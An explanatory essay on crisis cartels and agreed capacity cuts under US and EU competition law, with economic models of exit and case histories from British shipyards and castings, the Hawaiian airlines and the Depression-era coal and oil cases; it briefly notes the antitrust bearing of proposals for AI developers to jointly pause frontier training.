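# Crisis cartels and agreed capacity reduction under competition law

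## What a crisis cartel is and which legal tests it faces

A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to cut output or capacity, which they defend by pointing to their industry's distress. In its classic form, companies with half-empty plants agree that some will close and the rest will pay them to do so. British shipbuilders set up a company to buy out redundant yards in 1930, when their industry, which had expanded during the First World War, could no longer find enough orders. The company bought and shut yard after yard over the next eight years, according to the *National Shipbuilders Security* entry in Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. At the first yard, Napier and Miller's, it sold the contents and demolished what remained. A covenant banned shipbuilding on the site of at least one other yard for forty years. The company had a capital of only £10,000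 but could borrow up to £3 million, and most of the big yards favoured the scheme, according to a 1930 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

The yards that closed were not obviously the worst. Among the first was Beardmore's at Dalmuir, perhaps the most modern in Britain when it opened in 1906. Sir James Lithgow, the shipbuilder who promoted the scheme, sold it one of his own yards in 1933, and the Lithgow brothers spent the compensation on another yard two years later. Britain then had no competition statute to prevent this, but the same arrangement today would come up against competition law in the United States or the European Union.

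The term "crisis cartel" is used in two senses. Vitzilaiou's *Crisis Cartels* (2011) distinguishes cartels that form in a severe downturn without permission from those that a government allows or fosters. *Crisis cartels* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, draws the same distinction. Both kinds are relevant here if the parties, or the government behind them, offer the crisis as the justification. The agreements also differ in content. *Crisis Cartels* (2012), by the competition lawyer van de Walle de Ghelcke, sets out a scale from the ordinary hardcore cartel, which fixes prices, to the "pure restructuring agreement", which deals only with capacity, covers most of the market and ends after a set time.

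### Output, capacity and two kinds of surplus

An output restriction limits how much competitors produce or sell. A capacity reduction closes or withdraws the means of production, which limits how much they can produce later. Suppose ten firms can each make 100 units a week and each sells 50. If they agree to sell 45 each, weekly supply falls from 500 to 450 and the price rises, but the firms still pay the same amount to keep their idle plant. If instead five firms close and the other five run at full capacity, supply stays at 500 and the industry no longer pays for the upkeep of five plants.

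Defenders of capacity cuts rely on this arithmetic, which is correct but leaves out the effect on competition. Five firms running at their limit have little reason to undercut one another, since none of them could serve the extra customers. If demand recovers, output cannot rise until someone builds new capacity.

Real agreements are often less tidy than either version. In late 2008 the five strongest fish-farming companies in Greece notified the national competition authority of a six-month plan to deal with a glut of sea bream. Each week they would agree how much each company should sell and within what price range. No fish farm would close. Vitzilaiou, who had represented one of the companies, recounts that the authority found the plan aimed to prop up prices and would not restructure anything, and that it fined all five.

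The authority's reasoning rested partly on an older distinction between cyclical and structural overcapacity. Cyclical overcapacity is plant left idle by a temporary slump, while structural overcapacity is capacity that exceeds long-term demand. The Irish Competition Authority's *Notice on Agreements to Reduce Capacity* (2011) lists typical causes of structural overcapacity, including a change in technology, years of overinvestment, and state aid or political pressure that kept plants open that would otherwise have shut. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, gave a fuller definition in 1982. It required that all the companies concerned had, over a prolonged period, suffered a significant fall in capacity use, a drop in output and substantial operating losses, with no sign of lasting improvement in the medium term.

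The last part of that definition is a forecast. A company three years into a slump does not know for certain whether its overcapacity is structural, and it has a strong incentive to tell a regulator that it is.

For a long time, European practice held that only structural overcapacity could justify a joint cut. In a cyclical downturn, the market clears without help because demand recovers or the weakest firms leave. According to Oxera (2018), the Commission's premise is that crisis cartels are not a permissible way to remove excess capacity in a downturn. Kokkoris (2010), in *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?*, is more sympathetic to agreed cuts. When companies in an overbuilt industry shrink individually, the capacity that disappears may not be the least efficient. Kokkoris concludes that agreements among competitors are likely to leave the economy with better long-term prospects.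 This assumes that companies acting together would choose the right plants to close, which the experience of the shipyards does little to support.

Crisis cartels are also suspect because cartels tend to form in hard times. In a case brought by Imperial Chemical Industries, which Vitzilaiou cites, the EU's General Court said that if a sector's troubles were a reason to reduce the fine, nearly every cartel would get the reduction. Economic theory is less settled. Oxera's 2021 article cites work in which falling demand makes collusion harder to sustain, but also cases, such as French beef, in which falling demand seems to have set off a cartel. Either way, distress is too common among cartels to show which ones are excusable.

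### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Taken literally, this would outlaw much ordinary business, because almost any contract restrains somebody from dealing elsewhere. The Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and American courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

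Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The standard example is price-fixing among competitors. Another is a naked restraint on output, meaning a limit that serves no wider productive cooperation between the parties. Once the plaintiff or prosecutor proves that the agreement existed, the defendants cannot argue that the industry was collapsing, the price was fair or nobody suffered.

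Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The plaintiff starts by showing harm, for instance that the parties have market power and that prices went up. The defendants can answer with a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced it. These cases are long and expensive, and plaintiffs often lose them. The court's initial choice of rule therefore matters a great deal, and parties to an agreed cut will try hard to tie it to a larger joint project so that the rule of reason applies.

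A breach of Section 1 is a felony. FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* lists the maximum penalties as a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. The Justice Department generally reserves criminal charges for conduct under the per se rule. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2010, 76% of the individuals who were sentenced in its antitrust cases went to prison, and the average sentence was 30 months, according to the American contribution to *Crisis Cartels* (2011), a debate among competition authorities held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Private parties can also sue under the Clayton Act and, if they win, recover three times their loss (treble damages) plus the cost of the suit.

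In the same contribution to the OECD, the United States wrote that its antitrust law gives cartels no defence, exemption or lighter scale of penalties because of a downturn. A court may take account of a defendant's inability to pay a fine, but this depends on the defendant's own finances, not on the state of the industry.

### The European tests

The EU rule is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, and it has two steps. Article 101(1) bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. The treaty's examples include agreements to limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment. Older documents call Article 101 Article 85 or Article 81.

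An agreement may restrict competition either by object or by effect. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that EU law does not require proof of its effects. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), an authority judges this from the agreement's content, its aims and its economic and legal context. Bad intentions can count against the parties but are not required. In 2008, the Court of Justice held that an agreement among Irish beef processors to cut capacity was a restriction by object. An agreement that is not a restriction by object may still be a restriction by effect if it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation, compared with what would have happened without it.

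An agreement that fails the first step can still survive under Article 101(3), if it meets four conditions:

- The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- The agreement must not impose restrictions on the companies that are not indispensable to those objectives.
- The agreement must not give the companies the possibility of eliminating competition in a substantial part of the products in question.

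The companies must prove that they meet every condition. The Commission's guidelines define consumers as the parties' customers and later purchasers, and these consumers must be no worse off than before. Savings that the companies keep do not count as a benefit to consumers.

The third condition requires the restriction to be indispensable to the efficiency gains, as the Competition Authority's notice makes clear. The companies must therefore show that they could not have achieved the same gains by other means, such as a merger or waiting for market forces to reduce capacity. Showing that the agreement was indispensable to closing the plants by agreement is not enough, because every crisis cartel could show that.

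In the same notice, the Competition Authority rejects the old distinction between cyclical and structural overcapacity, because national courts that use it may be tempted to go easy on any industry that can prove its surplus is structural. This fits the treaty, since none of the four conditions mentions the cause of the surplus. But the distinction still seems to matter under the third condition. There the Competition Authority asks whether market forces would remove the surplus within a reasonable time, and a temporary slump is the clearest case in which they would. Structural overcapacity is therefore probably now one piece of evidence rather than a precondition.

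Restriction by object does not correspond closely to the American per se rule, nor restriction by effect to the rule of reason. An American court that applies the per se rule will not hear a justification, whereas in Europe the parties can try to justify even a restriction by object under Article 101(3). Article 101(1) does not contain a rule of reason either, and the Commission's guidelines reserve the weighing of benefits against harms for Article 101(3). Kokkoris describes a similar contrast between an American tradition of outright prohibition and a European one that tolerates some cartels and controls their abuse. That may be historically accurate, but it makes current European law sound more lenient than it is. In its submission to the OECD debate, which van de Walle de Ghelcke quotes, the EU warned that parties to such agreements would find it "very difficult" to succeed under Article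 101(3).

Penalties also differ. An agreement that fails both steps is void, and the Commission can fine the companies, but EU law does not provide for prison sentences. Some national laws, including Ireland's, provide for criminal penalties.

### Three ways out of the ban

Agreed cuts have nonetheless gone ahead lawfully by three routes. One is exemption by an authority. The Commission exempted a joint capacity cut by makers of synthetic fibres in 1984 and another by Dutch brickmakers in 1994. Until 2004, companies notified agreements to the Commission and asked for clearance. The Commission's guidelines of that year, in the Official Journal of the European Union, explain that an agreement is now lawful if it meets the four conditions and unlawful if it doesn't, without any prior decision. Companies have to judge this for themselves and defend their judgment if someone challenges it, so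 a firm about to scrap a factory has less legal certainty than it had under the old system.

Legislatures can also exempt such agreements by statute. In the 1930s the US Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries write codes that set prices and production quotas and restricted entry. The narrower Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 allows competing local newspapers to share printing plants and set advertising rates together, as long as their newsrooms stay separate.

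The remaining route is a quota imposed by government. Article 101 does not apply where national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. Under the US doctrine of state action immunity, antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. Official encouragement is not enough in Europe. The competition authority fined the Greek fish farmers even though the responsible minister had supported their initiative.

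These rules now matter to artificial intelligence (AI) developers because proposals made in 2026 would have rival companies jointly slow or stop frontier training runs. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new AI model at or beyond the current limit of capability. AI developers would cite danger to the public as their justification, whereas shipbuilders and beef processors cited excess capacity. But an agreement among rivals not to train would still limit production, and the treaty's list also includes limits on technical development and investment.

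## Why overbuilt industries shrink slowly and what an agreed cut changes

A plant that reports a loss may still be worth running. Suppose a steelworks has sales of 100 million a year, spends 90 million on wages, energy and materials, and owes 30 million in interest. Its accounts show a loss of 20 million. But the owner owes the interest whether or not the furnaces run, so closing would raise the loss to 30 million. The money spent building the works is a sunk cost, which closing would not recover. Only the avoidable costs, here the 90 million, matter to the decision. The owner will probably keep going until sales drop below that figure or expensive equipment wears out, which can take decades in heavy industry.

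Closing a plant also costs money. Baden-Fuller (1990), in *Competition and Co-operation*, studied British makers of steel castings (parts made by pouring molten steel into a mould) during a long decline. Foundry equipment is hard to move or to use for anything else, and an owner who closes a foundry has to dismantle it, clean up the site and give the workers severance pay. Some firms whose only business was a single foundry calculated that closing would cost more than 30% of a year's sales. Some diversified firms, which could move managers and workers elsewhere in the group, expected closing to cost close to nothing.

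The industry's output fell from 268,000 tonnes in 1975 to 115,000 in 1983, a drop of 57%. Capacity fell by only 26%, and by 1983 the foundries were running at 58% of capacity. The delay was partly due to misjudgment. Every earlier slump had ended in a recovery, and most managers expected another recovery in 1978. Between 1975 and 1977 they raised investment from 4% of turnover to more than 6%, while orders and profits were falling, and a government aid scheme was meant to add up to 12% to the industry's capacity. An agreement among competitors would not have helped then, since most of them expected the same recovery.

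Even after managers accept that demand will not recover, each firm would prefer that a competitor close. The firm that closes bears the whole cost of closing, while its competitors gain its customers and benefit from the higher price.

### The war of attrition

Economists analyse this standoff with the war of attrition, a model John Maynard Smith devised in the 1970s for animals that compete for a prize by trying to outwait each other. Suppose two identical firms are in a market with room for one. While both stay, each loses c a year. When one leaves, it gets nothing more, and the survivor has the market to itself, which is worth V. For simplicity, this example ignores interest.

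Neither firm can stick to a timetable that the other knows. If B knew that A would quit in year three, B would wait, and A would do better to quit today. One possible outcome is that a firm leaves at once because it is sure its rival never will. But if the firms are alike, nothing determines which of them that should be. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm leaves at random, at a rate that keeps the other exactly undecided between staying and going. Call this rate λ. For B, staying a short time dt costs c dt and brings a chance λ dt of winning V. B is undecided only if the two are equal:

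c dt = λV dt, so λ = c/V.

With c = 10 and V = 100, each firm leaves at a rate of 0.1 a year. The contest ends when either firm leaves, which happens at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it lasts five years on average. The two firms together lose 20 a year, so their average joint loss is 100, the entire prize. This loss equals the prize for any c and V, because the average wait is V/(2c) years and the firms together lose 2c a year. The chance that both firms are still there after ten years is about 14%.

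A subsidy makes the wait longer. If the government covers half of each firm's losses, c falls to 5 and the average wait doubles to ten years. The firms still lose 100 between them, and taxpayers lose another 100. Baden-Fuller's *Introduction* (1990) to the book that contains the castings study explains that a government that lets a plant close takes on the cost of unemployment, while plants in other countries get some of the benefit. Governments therefore also have a reason to wait for others to let plants close first.

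Part of these losses goes to customers, who pay less while two firms compete in a market with room for only one. Counting the whole 100 as a saving from an agreement ignores this benefit to customers.

### Which firm gives way

Competitors are rarely identical, and the wrong one may leave the market. In an example from Baden-Fuller's introduction, firm A loses 1.5 and firm B loses 1 if both stay. A would earn 3 if it had the market to itself, while B would earn 2. It would be better for B to leave, since A would earn more alone. But B loses less by waiting, and if A believes that B will stay whatever happens, A will leave.

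Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, showed when such a threat is believable. Suppose demand is falling steadily and each firm has one plant, which it must either run in full or shut. From year 3 the market cannot support both firms. Alone, the large firm could survive until year 10, and the small one, which needs fewer customers, until year 15. The large firm will therefore leave by year 10. Shortly before then, the small firm will accept losses, because it will then have a monopoly for five years. The large firm foresees this, so it gains nothing by staying through year 9. But if the large firm will leave by year 9, the small firm will also stay through year 8, and the same reasoning runs back to year 3, so the large firm leaves as soon as the market cannot support both.

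This result assumes that the two firms have the same unit costs. Strong economies of scale can reverse it, but the paper's numerical examples suggest that the large firm may need a surprisingly big cost advantage to outlast the small one. The model also assumes that both firms know how demand will fall, and under that assumption neither fights to outlast the other. Firms that do fight for years are probably unsure about demand or about each other.

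Most firms can also shrink without closing. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) modelled firms that adjust capacity gradually and found that the large ones cut first, until they are the size of their formerly smaller rivals. Large firms have more reason to withdraw output because they earn the resulting higher price on more units. If a cut raises the price by 1, a firm that still sells 50 units gains 50 on them, while a firm that still sells 10 gains 10.

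In *Exit with Multiplant Firms*, Whinston (1988) extended the 1985 model to firms with several plants each and found no natural way to generalise its prediction about exit. Suppose one firm has two plants of size 30 and its rival has a single plant of size 40. The first firm is larger, but it can close one plant and keep competing with the other, which is now the smaller of the two left in the market. Whinston concluded that predicting which firm will close which plants often takes intimate knowledge of the industry.

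The evidence is mixed, much as this would suggest. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, examined closures in 30 chemical products. Small plants closed more often, and most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. In British steel castings, the two largest firms, F. H. Lloyd and the Weir Group, closed three plants between 1978 and 1981, with nearly 7% of the industry's capacity. These were not the industry's least profitable plants. Baden-Fuller reports that their managers came to feel that "the wrong plants were closing" and that somebody else should take a turn.

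This supports Kokkoris's point that firms that shrink separately may not remove the least efficient capacity.

### Who gains when four firms become three

Suppose four identical firms serve a market in which the price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each unit costs 20 to make, and each firm also pays a fixed 300 a year to keep its plant going. As in Cournot's model, each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given. A firm that sells q units earns (80 − Q)q before the fixed cost. Selling one more unit brings in 80 − Q but lowers the price by 1 on the q units it already sells, so the firm expands until 80 − Q = q. With n firms, Q = nq, so each firm sells 80/(n + 1).

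In the table, consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus industry profit.

| | Four firms | Three firms | Two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 36 | 40 | 46.7 |
| Output per firm | 16 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Total output | 64 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Profit per firm | −44 | 100 | 411 |
| Industry profit | −176 | 300 | 822 |
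| Consumer surplus | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1,422 |
| Total welfare | 1,872 | 2,100 | 2,244 |

When one of the four firms closes, the price rises from 36 to 40. Consumers lose 248, nearly all of it because they pay 4 more for each of the 60 units they still buy. Industry profit rises by 476, so total welfare rises by 228.

The gain arises because the fourth firm mostly duplicates the others. It sells 16 units, but the other three would have sold 12 of those without it, so it adds only 4 units to total output. Those 4 units are worth 72 more to buyers than they cost to make, but the fourth firm's plant costs the industry 300 a year.

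A regulator applying a total-welfare test would approve the closure, but one applying a consumer test, such as the one in Article 101(3), would reject it. The industry saves 300 in plant upkeep, but this does not help its customers, because the price in this model depends on the cost of making one more unit, which does not include upkeep. For three firms to keep the price at 36, the cost of each unit would have to fall by more than a quarter, from 20 to about 14.7. Moving production to the best plants might achieve some of this reduction, but the four plants here are identical, so closing one does not lower the cost of each unit.

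The total-welfare test also supports cutting the industry below three firms. Going from three to two adds another 144 to total welfare, although all three firms are profitable and none is in distress. Total welfare is 2,100 with either three firms or a monopoly. If the test justifies closing the fourth plant, that justification therefore depends very little on the industry being in crisis.

Closing the plant saves the full 300 only if all of it is avoidable. If most of it is interest on old debt, closing saves much less. Once the avoidable part falls below 72, closing the plant lowers total welfare as well as harming consumers. Firms that ask permission for a joint cut will naturally quote the full 300.

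### The case for an agreement, and the trouble with negotiating one

In the two-firm war of attrition, an agreement on the first day could save the firms 100. One would leave, the other would pay it 50, and both would be better off, since fighting leaves each with nothing on average. Payments can also get the right firm to leave. In Baden-Fuller's example, A could offer B 2.5 to go, which is more than the 2 B would earn by winning, and A would still keep 0.5. This is the best argument for crisis cartels, and it is sound as far as the firms are concerned.

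In practice, the talks can delay closures. Baden-Fuller describes how the announcement of a meeting often halted closures that were already coming. A firm that had decided to leave but had not yet destroyed its plant would wait, in case the others could be made to pay for its closure. In industries with many firms, the delays lasted years.

A small addition to the model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose talks produce a deal at a rate of 0.1 a year. The deal gives each firm 50, and a firm that leaves before the deal gets nothing. Waiting now brings each firm an expected 5 a year from the talks, which covers half its losses. The rival's exit rate therefore has to be only 0.05, instead of 0.1, to make the firm indifferent between staying and leaving. The combined rate of a deal or an exit is 0.1 for the deal plus 0.05 for each firm, or 0.2 a year. This is the same as without talks,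 so the average wait is still five years. Talks shorten the wait only if a deal arrives at a rate above 0.2 a year, and at that rate no firm leaves voluntarily.

The castings makers tried to cut capacity together. In late 1980 and early 1981, executives from five firms with nearly half the industry's output met and agreed that capacity had to come down, preferably at the smaller firms. The merchant bank Lazard designed a fund, financed by the industry and the government, to pay small firms to close. In April 1982, Lazard announced a pilot scheme in which two large firms and the government paid five small foundries to close. The closing firms received about 30% of a year's sales and had together made about 1% of the industry's output.

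Baden-Fuller found that the full scheme was much harder to arrange. Few firms beyond the original five offered money, and Lloyd, the largest, pulled out after a takeover raid. Owners of small foundries suspected the large firms of trying to take their market share. Few offered to close, which would make sense if the payment was less than the cost of closing. In 1983 the industry's capacity fell by 16%, but output fell by a quarter, so the remaining foundries used a smaller share of their capacity than before.

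Bower, another contributor to the same book, thinks timing decides whether cooperation works. At first managers expect demand to recover, and then they blame their competitors and wait for them to leave the industry. Agreements fail at both stages and help only once managers have accepted that their own firm has too much plant and have begun to deal with it. If Bower is right, agreements work best for firms that are already closing plant on their own, which makes it harder to argue that the agreement was indispensable.

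### Mergers, buyouts and bankruptcy

Firms can also remove capacity by merging. Two of the four firms in the example could merge and shut one of their plants, turning a combined loss of 88 a year into a profit of 100 without the consent of the other two. Nishiwaki (2016), in *Horizontal mergers and divestment dynamics in a sunset industry*, found that merged firms in Japanese cement tended to cut capacity more actively, and that total welfare rose while consumers lost. If the same plant closes, customers are no better off under a merger than under a cartel. But a competition authority can usually examine a merger in advance, and the firms outside it have made no commitments to each other.

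Outsiders gain more from a merger than the firms that merge. In the example, each outsider gains 144 a year, while the merging pair gains 188, or 94 for each of the original firms. Each firm would therefore prefer that others merge, so firms again wait for one another to act.

One firm could also buy a rival and close it, which would raise the buyer's profit by 144 a year. The rival's owner could reasonably hold out for at most the 100 a year it would earn if some other firm left instead, so both could gain from a deal. There is much less room for such a deal in a fragmented industry. About 60 smaller plants shared a quarter of the British steel castings market, and buying and closing one would hardly have raised the price. Still, Baden-Fuller concludes that deals between two firms that trusted each other sometimes helped, whereas large industry-wide meetings usually got in the way.

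Mounting losses can end a deadlock by bringing down a firm or its management, but bankruptcy removes the owner and not necessarily the plant. Creditors may sell the plant cheaply to a buyer who, free of the old debt, can undercut everyone else. The order in which firms fail also depends on how much they borrowed, so a firm with a modern plant may fail early because it took out large loans to build it. This is a fair argument for agreed cuts, but it is weaker when the alternative is a merger or buyout, which can close the plant itself.

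### When the cut outlasts the crisis

The effect of coordination is hard to isolate in real industries because nobody can observe the same slump with and without an agreement. Hampton and Sherstyuk (2010), in *Demand Shocks, Capacity Coordination and Industry Performance*, therefore used laboratory experiments to test how explicit capacity coordination affected prices and sellers' ability to adjust after demand fell in markets with few sellers. Coordination sped up the adjustment and also had a clear pro-collusive effect on the sellers' behaviour.

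Both sides of the argument can use this result. The gain in speed may carry over less well to real industries than the collusion, since participants in a laboratory don't have to lay off workers or clean up a foundry. The collusion is harder to dismiss, because real competitors who agree on capacity also learn a good deal about each other's plans.

After a capacity cut, firms may price differently even without further talks. In pricing experiments with two or three sellers, Fonseca and Normann (2013) found that more capacity led to lower prices when the number of sellers stayed the same, although prices fell less than theory predicted. They saw little tacit collusion (keeping prices up without an explicit agreement), and only where there were two sellers with low capacity. Those are roughly the conditions in a two-firm industry that has just agreed to scrap its spare plant.

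The case Hampton and Sherstyuk had in mind began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US Congress let airlines apply for temporary antitrust immunity to coordinate capacity on certain routes within a state. According to *Collusive Duopoly* (Blair, Mak and Bonham, 2007), only Aloha Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines used the immunity, and they used it to cut the number of seats between Hawaii's main islands. When the two applied, the Department of Justice (2002) objected that higher fares and poorer service would seriously harm passengers.

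Kamita (2010), in *Analyzing the Effects of Temporary Antitrust Immunity*, found that fares rose while the airlines were coordinating and stayed high after the immunity expired, until a new airline entered the market two years later.

An airline can add flights or lease an aircraft fairly quickly, so a physical shortage of seats probably does not explain those two years. It seems more likely that the airlines had got used to not competing very hard. In industries with heavy plant, the loss of physical capacity adds to this effect. CCLE, a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, writes that capacity "has memory" in a note on a 2026 article by Fagart and Boshoff about estimating the damage from capacity cartels. A price can change the day after a cartel ends, but a demolished plant takes years to replace, if anyone replaces it at all.

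## How American courts judged distressed industries in the Depression

The US Supreme Court twice judged competitors who defended a joint scheme by citing their industry's collapse. It ruled for a group of coal producers in 1933 and against a group of oil companies in 1940. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the later one is the main reason American law now does not accept an industry's distress as a defence.

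### A common sales agent for 137 coal producers

The bituminous (soft) coal industry was overbuilt well before the Depression because owners had opened too many mines during and just after the First World War. In *United States v. Appalachian Coals*, Circuit Judge Parker (1932) found that by the early 1930s the country's mines could produce more than 700 million tons a year, while buyers wanted less than 500 million. Demand had once doubled every decade, but users had learned to burn coal more efficiently and were switching to oil, natural gas and hydroelectric power, so the overcapacity was structural.

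Two selling practices made things worse. Mines screened their coal into sizes and loaded all the sizes into railway cars at once, including sizes nobody had ordered. Cars of unsold coal blocked the yard, and if the owner sent them off without a buyer, the railway soon charged for the delay. The owner therefore sold this "distress coal" for whatever it would fetch. Producers also offered the same coal through several agents, which the trade called pyramiding, and this made the supply look larger than it was.

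In early 1932, 137 producers in Virginia, West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee formed a joint selling company, Appalachian Coals. It followed a National Coal Association plan to place all sales with regional agencies, according to Time's *Business Good Combination*. The producers owned the company in proportion to their capacity and gave it the exclusive right to sell their coal. Its president and vice presidents would set prices, aiming to sell as much coal as they could at the highest prices obtainable. If orders fell short of output, the company would divide them among the producers.

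The plan would restrict output whenever the company set the price too high to sell all the coal, although no mine was to close and no producer promised to dig less. A producer whose coal did not sell at the company's price could not sell it any other way, so, as Parker pointed out, the mine would have to stand idle.

The producers' market share depended on what one compared them with. In 1929, the last year with complete figures, they mined 58 million tons.

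| Coal mined in 1929 | Million tons | Share of the 137 producers |
|---|---|---|
| All bituminous coal east of the Mississippi | 484.8 | 12% |
| Appalachian territory and its immediate surroundings | 107.0 | 54% |
| The same area, without mines that mainly supplied their owners | 90.6 | 64% |
| Commercially sold coal from the Appalachian territory alone | 78.6 | 74% |

None of these measures is quite right, because freight costs determined where a mine could sell. Coal from the Appalachian area made up 96% of rail shipments into South Carolina and 73% of those into southern Michigan, but less than 10% of those into Illinois outside Chicago. Parker did not calculate how much of this coal came from the 137 producers. If their share of shipments matched their 54% share of the area's production, they supplied about half of the coal shipped by rail into South Carolina and at most about 5% of that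 shipped into Illinois outside Chicago.

The producers told the Department of Justice about the plan before they started, and the government sued to stop it. Parker and two other judges heard the case. They found that the producers had acted openly and fairly, and that the company could not monopolise any market or dictate the market price. They prohibited the plan anyway, because it would end price competition among the members and because the company would control so much coal that its prices were bound to affect everyone else's.

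The producers had a good argument that 137 small companies sharing a sales office should not be worse off than if they had merged. The Supreme Court had held that size alone did not make US Steel unlawful, even though it had absorbed many competitors. Parker replied that companies usually grow large because large-scale production is cheaper, and that a court can hardly break up a merged company without harming the public. Independent producers acting together, however, influence prices only through their agreement, and a court can restore competition simply by forbidding it.

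Precedent supported Parker. An appeals court had condemned a similar agency that sold only about 1.5 million tons a year for fourteen coal companies. Black (1933), in *Monopolies*, pointed out that West Virginia's highest court had also struck down a "strikingly similar" agency about 25 years earlier.

The Supreme Court nevertheless reversed Parker's decision on March 13, 1933, by eight votes to one, according to Ballotpedia's *Appalachian Coals, Inc., et al. v. United States (1933)*. The Court restated its reasons seven years later in its opinion in the oil case, published in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 310* (1940). It had regarded the plan as a fair and open attempt to help the industry recover. It had seen neither an intention nor a power to fix market prices, since the members' coal would still face active competition wherever they sold it. It had also reasoned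 that correcting abuses was not illegal just because it might well make prices steadier or fairer. Because the company had not yet sold any coal, the Court let the trial court take the case up again if the plan turned out to restrain trade unduly in practice.

Both courts accepted that Appalachian Coals could not set the market price, but they disagreed about whether this mattered. Parker thought it was enough that the company would influence the price.

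The Supreme Court relied on competition from other coal fields, but its ruling encouraged producers there to stop competing too. Parker had heard testimony that producers in a number of those fields were thinking of organising similar agencies if this one proved lawful.

The plan also would not have removed the surplus of some 200 million tons. A share of the orders at a better price would have cut each producer's losses and so prolonged the war of attrition, as a subsidy would.

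### How the oil companies propped up gasoline

The oil case, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, also began with a glut. Prospectors discovered a huge oil field in East Texas in 1930, and at one point crude sold there for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Many producers pumped more than state limits allowed, and refiners who bought this cheap "hot oil" undercut those who obeyed the law.

Small independent refiners suffered most. They had little storage, so they had to sell gasoline as fast as they made it. If they shut down temporarily, they would probably lose their crude supply and their regular customers. Any gasoline they could not sell to regular customers became "distress gasoline", which they sold for any price they could get.

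From 1933 the industry operated under a code drawn up under the National Industrial Recovery Act, and federal officials approved several programmes in which large companies bought up the surplus. These achieved little. In early 1935 the large refiners, known as the majors, set up a programme without formal approval. Its leader was Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum. The U.S. Supreme Court pieced together how it worked from more than 1,000 exhibits:

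1. Each month, the secretary of a refiners' association asked the independents in the Mid-Continent field, around Oklahoma, how much gasoline they would have without a regular buyer. The answer was usually 600 to 800 railway tank cars.
2. At a monthly meeting, the majors decided who would buy how much from whom. Each had one or more independents as its regular "dancing partners". The name came from a joke about introducing wallflowers at a country dance.
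3. Each major bought its partner's surplus at the "fair going market price". A subcommittee kept track of that price and discouraged the majors from beating the small refiners down. Several times in the spring of 1935 one of its members recommended a price to some of the majors, each time a little above the last.

The major oil companies began buying on March 7, 1935, and took 757 tank cars of gasoline before the end of the month. They signed no contracts and set no penalties, but some cancelled or turned down profitable deals elsewhere to do their part. A second programme took surplus gasoline off the market in East Texas to keep it from moving north and undercutting the first.

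The majors could raise the price of gasoline even while paying only the market price. Suppose 100 tank cars of gasoline come to market in a week. Ordinary buyers will take 80 of them at 5 cents a gallon, but will take all 100 only at 4 cents. If the majors buy nothing, refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline undercut each other until the price falls to 4 cents. If the majors buy 20 cars, the other 80 sell at 5 cents. The majors also pay 5 cents, but that is the market price only because of their purchases.

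The scheme was profitable because prices in the small spot market, where gasoline was sold for prompt delivery, determined prices in a much larger market. Most gasoline in the Midwest was not sold on the spot market, but at least 80% of the majors' contracts with wholesalers tied the price to published spot quotations. At the pump, most sellers followed Standard Oil of Indiana, which added freight, taxes and 5.5 cents to the spot price. In 1935 the majors sold over 4 billion gallons in the region. That year, the companies that stood trial bought about 64 million gallons from the fourteen Mid-Continent independents named in the indictment. At 5 cents a gallon, this gasoline cost them roughly $3 million and could be resold, while an extra cent on 4 billion gallons was worth $40 million.

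Between March 4 and June 3, 1935, the low spot quotation for the majors' ordinary gasoline rose from 4.375 to 5.625 cents a gallon, and the average pre-tax price at Standard's service stations rose from 12.56 to 13.56 cents.

It is unclear how much of this the buying caused. A new federal ban on shipping hot oil between states took effect just as the buying started, and national demand was 7% higher in 1935 than the year before. The trial judge excluded the companies' evidence that an earlier crackdown on hot oil, in late 1934, had raised the spot price by about the same amount within six weeks. No witness tried to say how much of the rise came from the buying programmes.

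A jury in Wisconsin convicted the companies. An appeals court ordered a new trial, ruling that the jury should have considered whether the restraint was reasonable. In 1940 the Supreme Court restored the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals, by five votes to two. The fines were $5,000 for each company and $1,000 for each individual.

### "Ruinous competition" and official encouragement

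Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that a combination formed to raise, lower or stabilise a price, and which has that effect, is illegal per se, whatever means the parties use. The Court held that the major oil companies had fixed prices by putting a floor under the market, even though they had never agreed on a uniform price and had made between 85% and 90% of their purchases at or below the lowest published quotation. Prosecutors did not have to separate the effect of the buying from that of the ban on hot oil, because it was enough that the buying had contributed to the rise in prices.

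The companies answered that they had only removed a competitive evil and let prices return to normal. Six makers of cast-iron pipe had used this defence in the 1890s, arguing that without their agreement they would ruin each other. William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, held that the need to keep the firms from "committing financial suicide", however great, did not justify the agreement. Parker relied on that decision in 1932.

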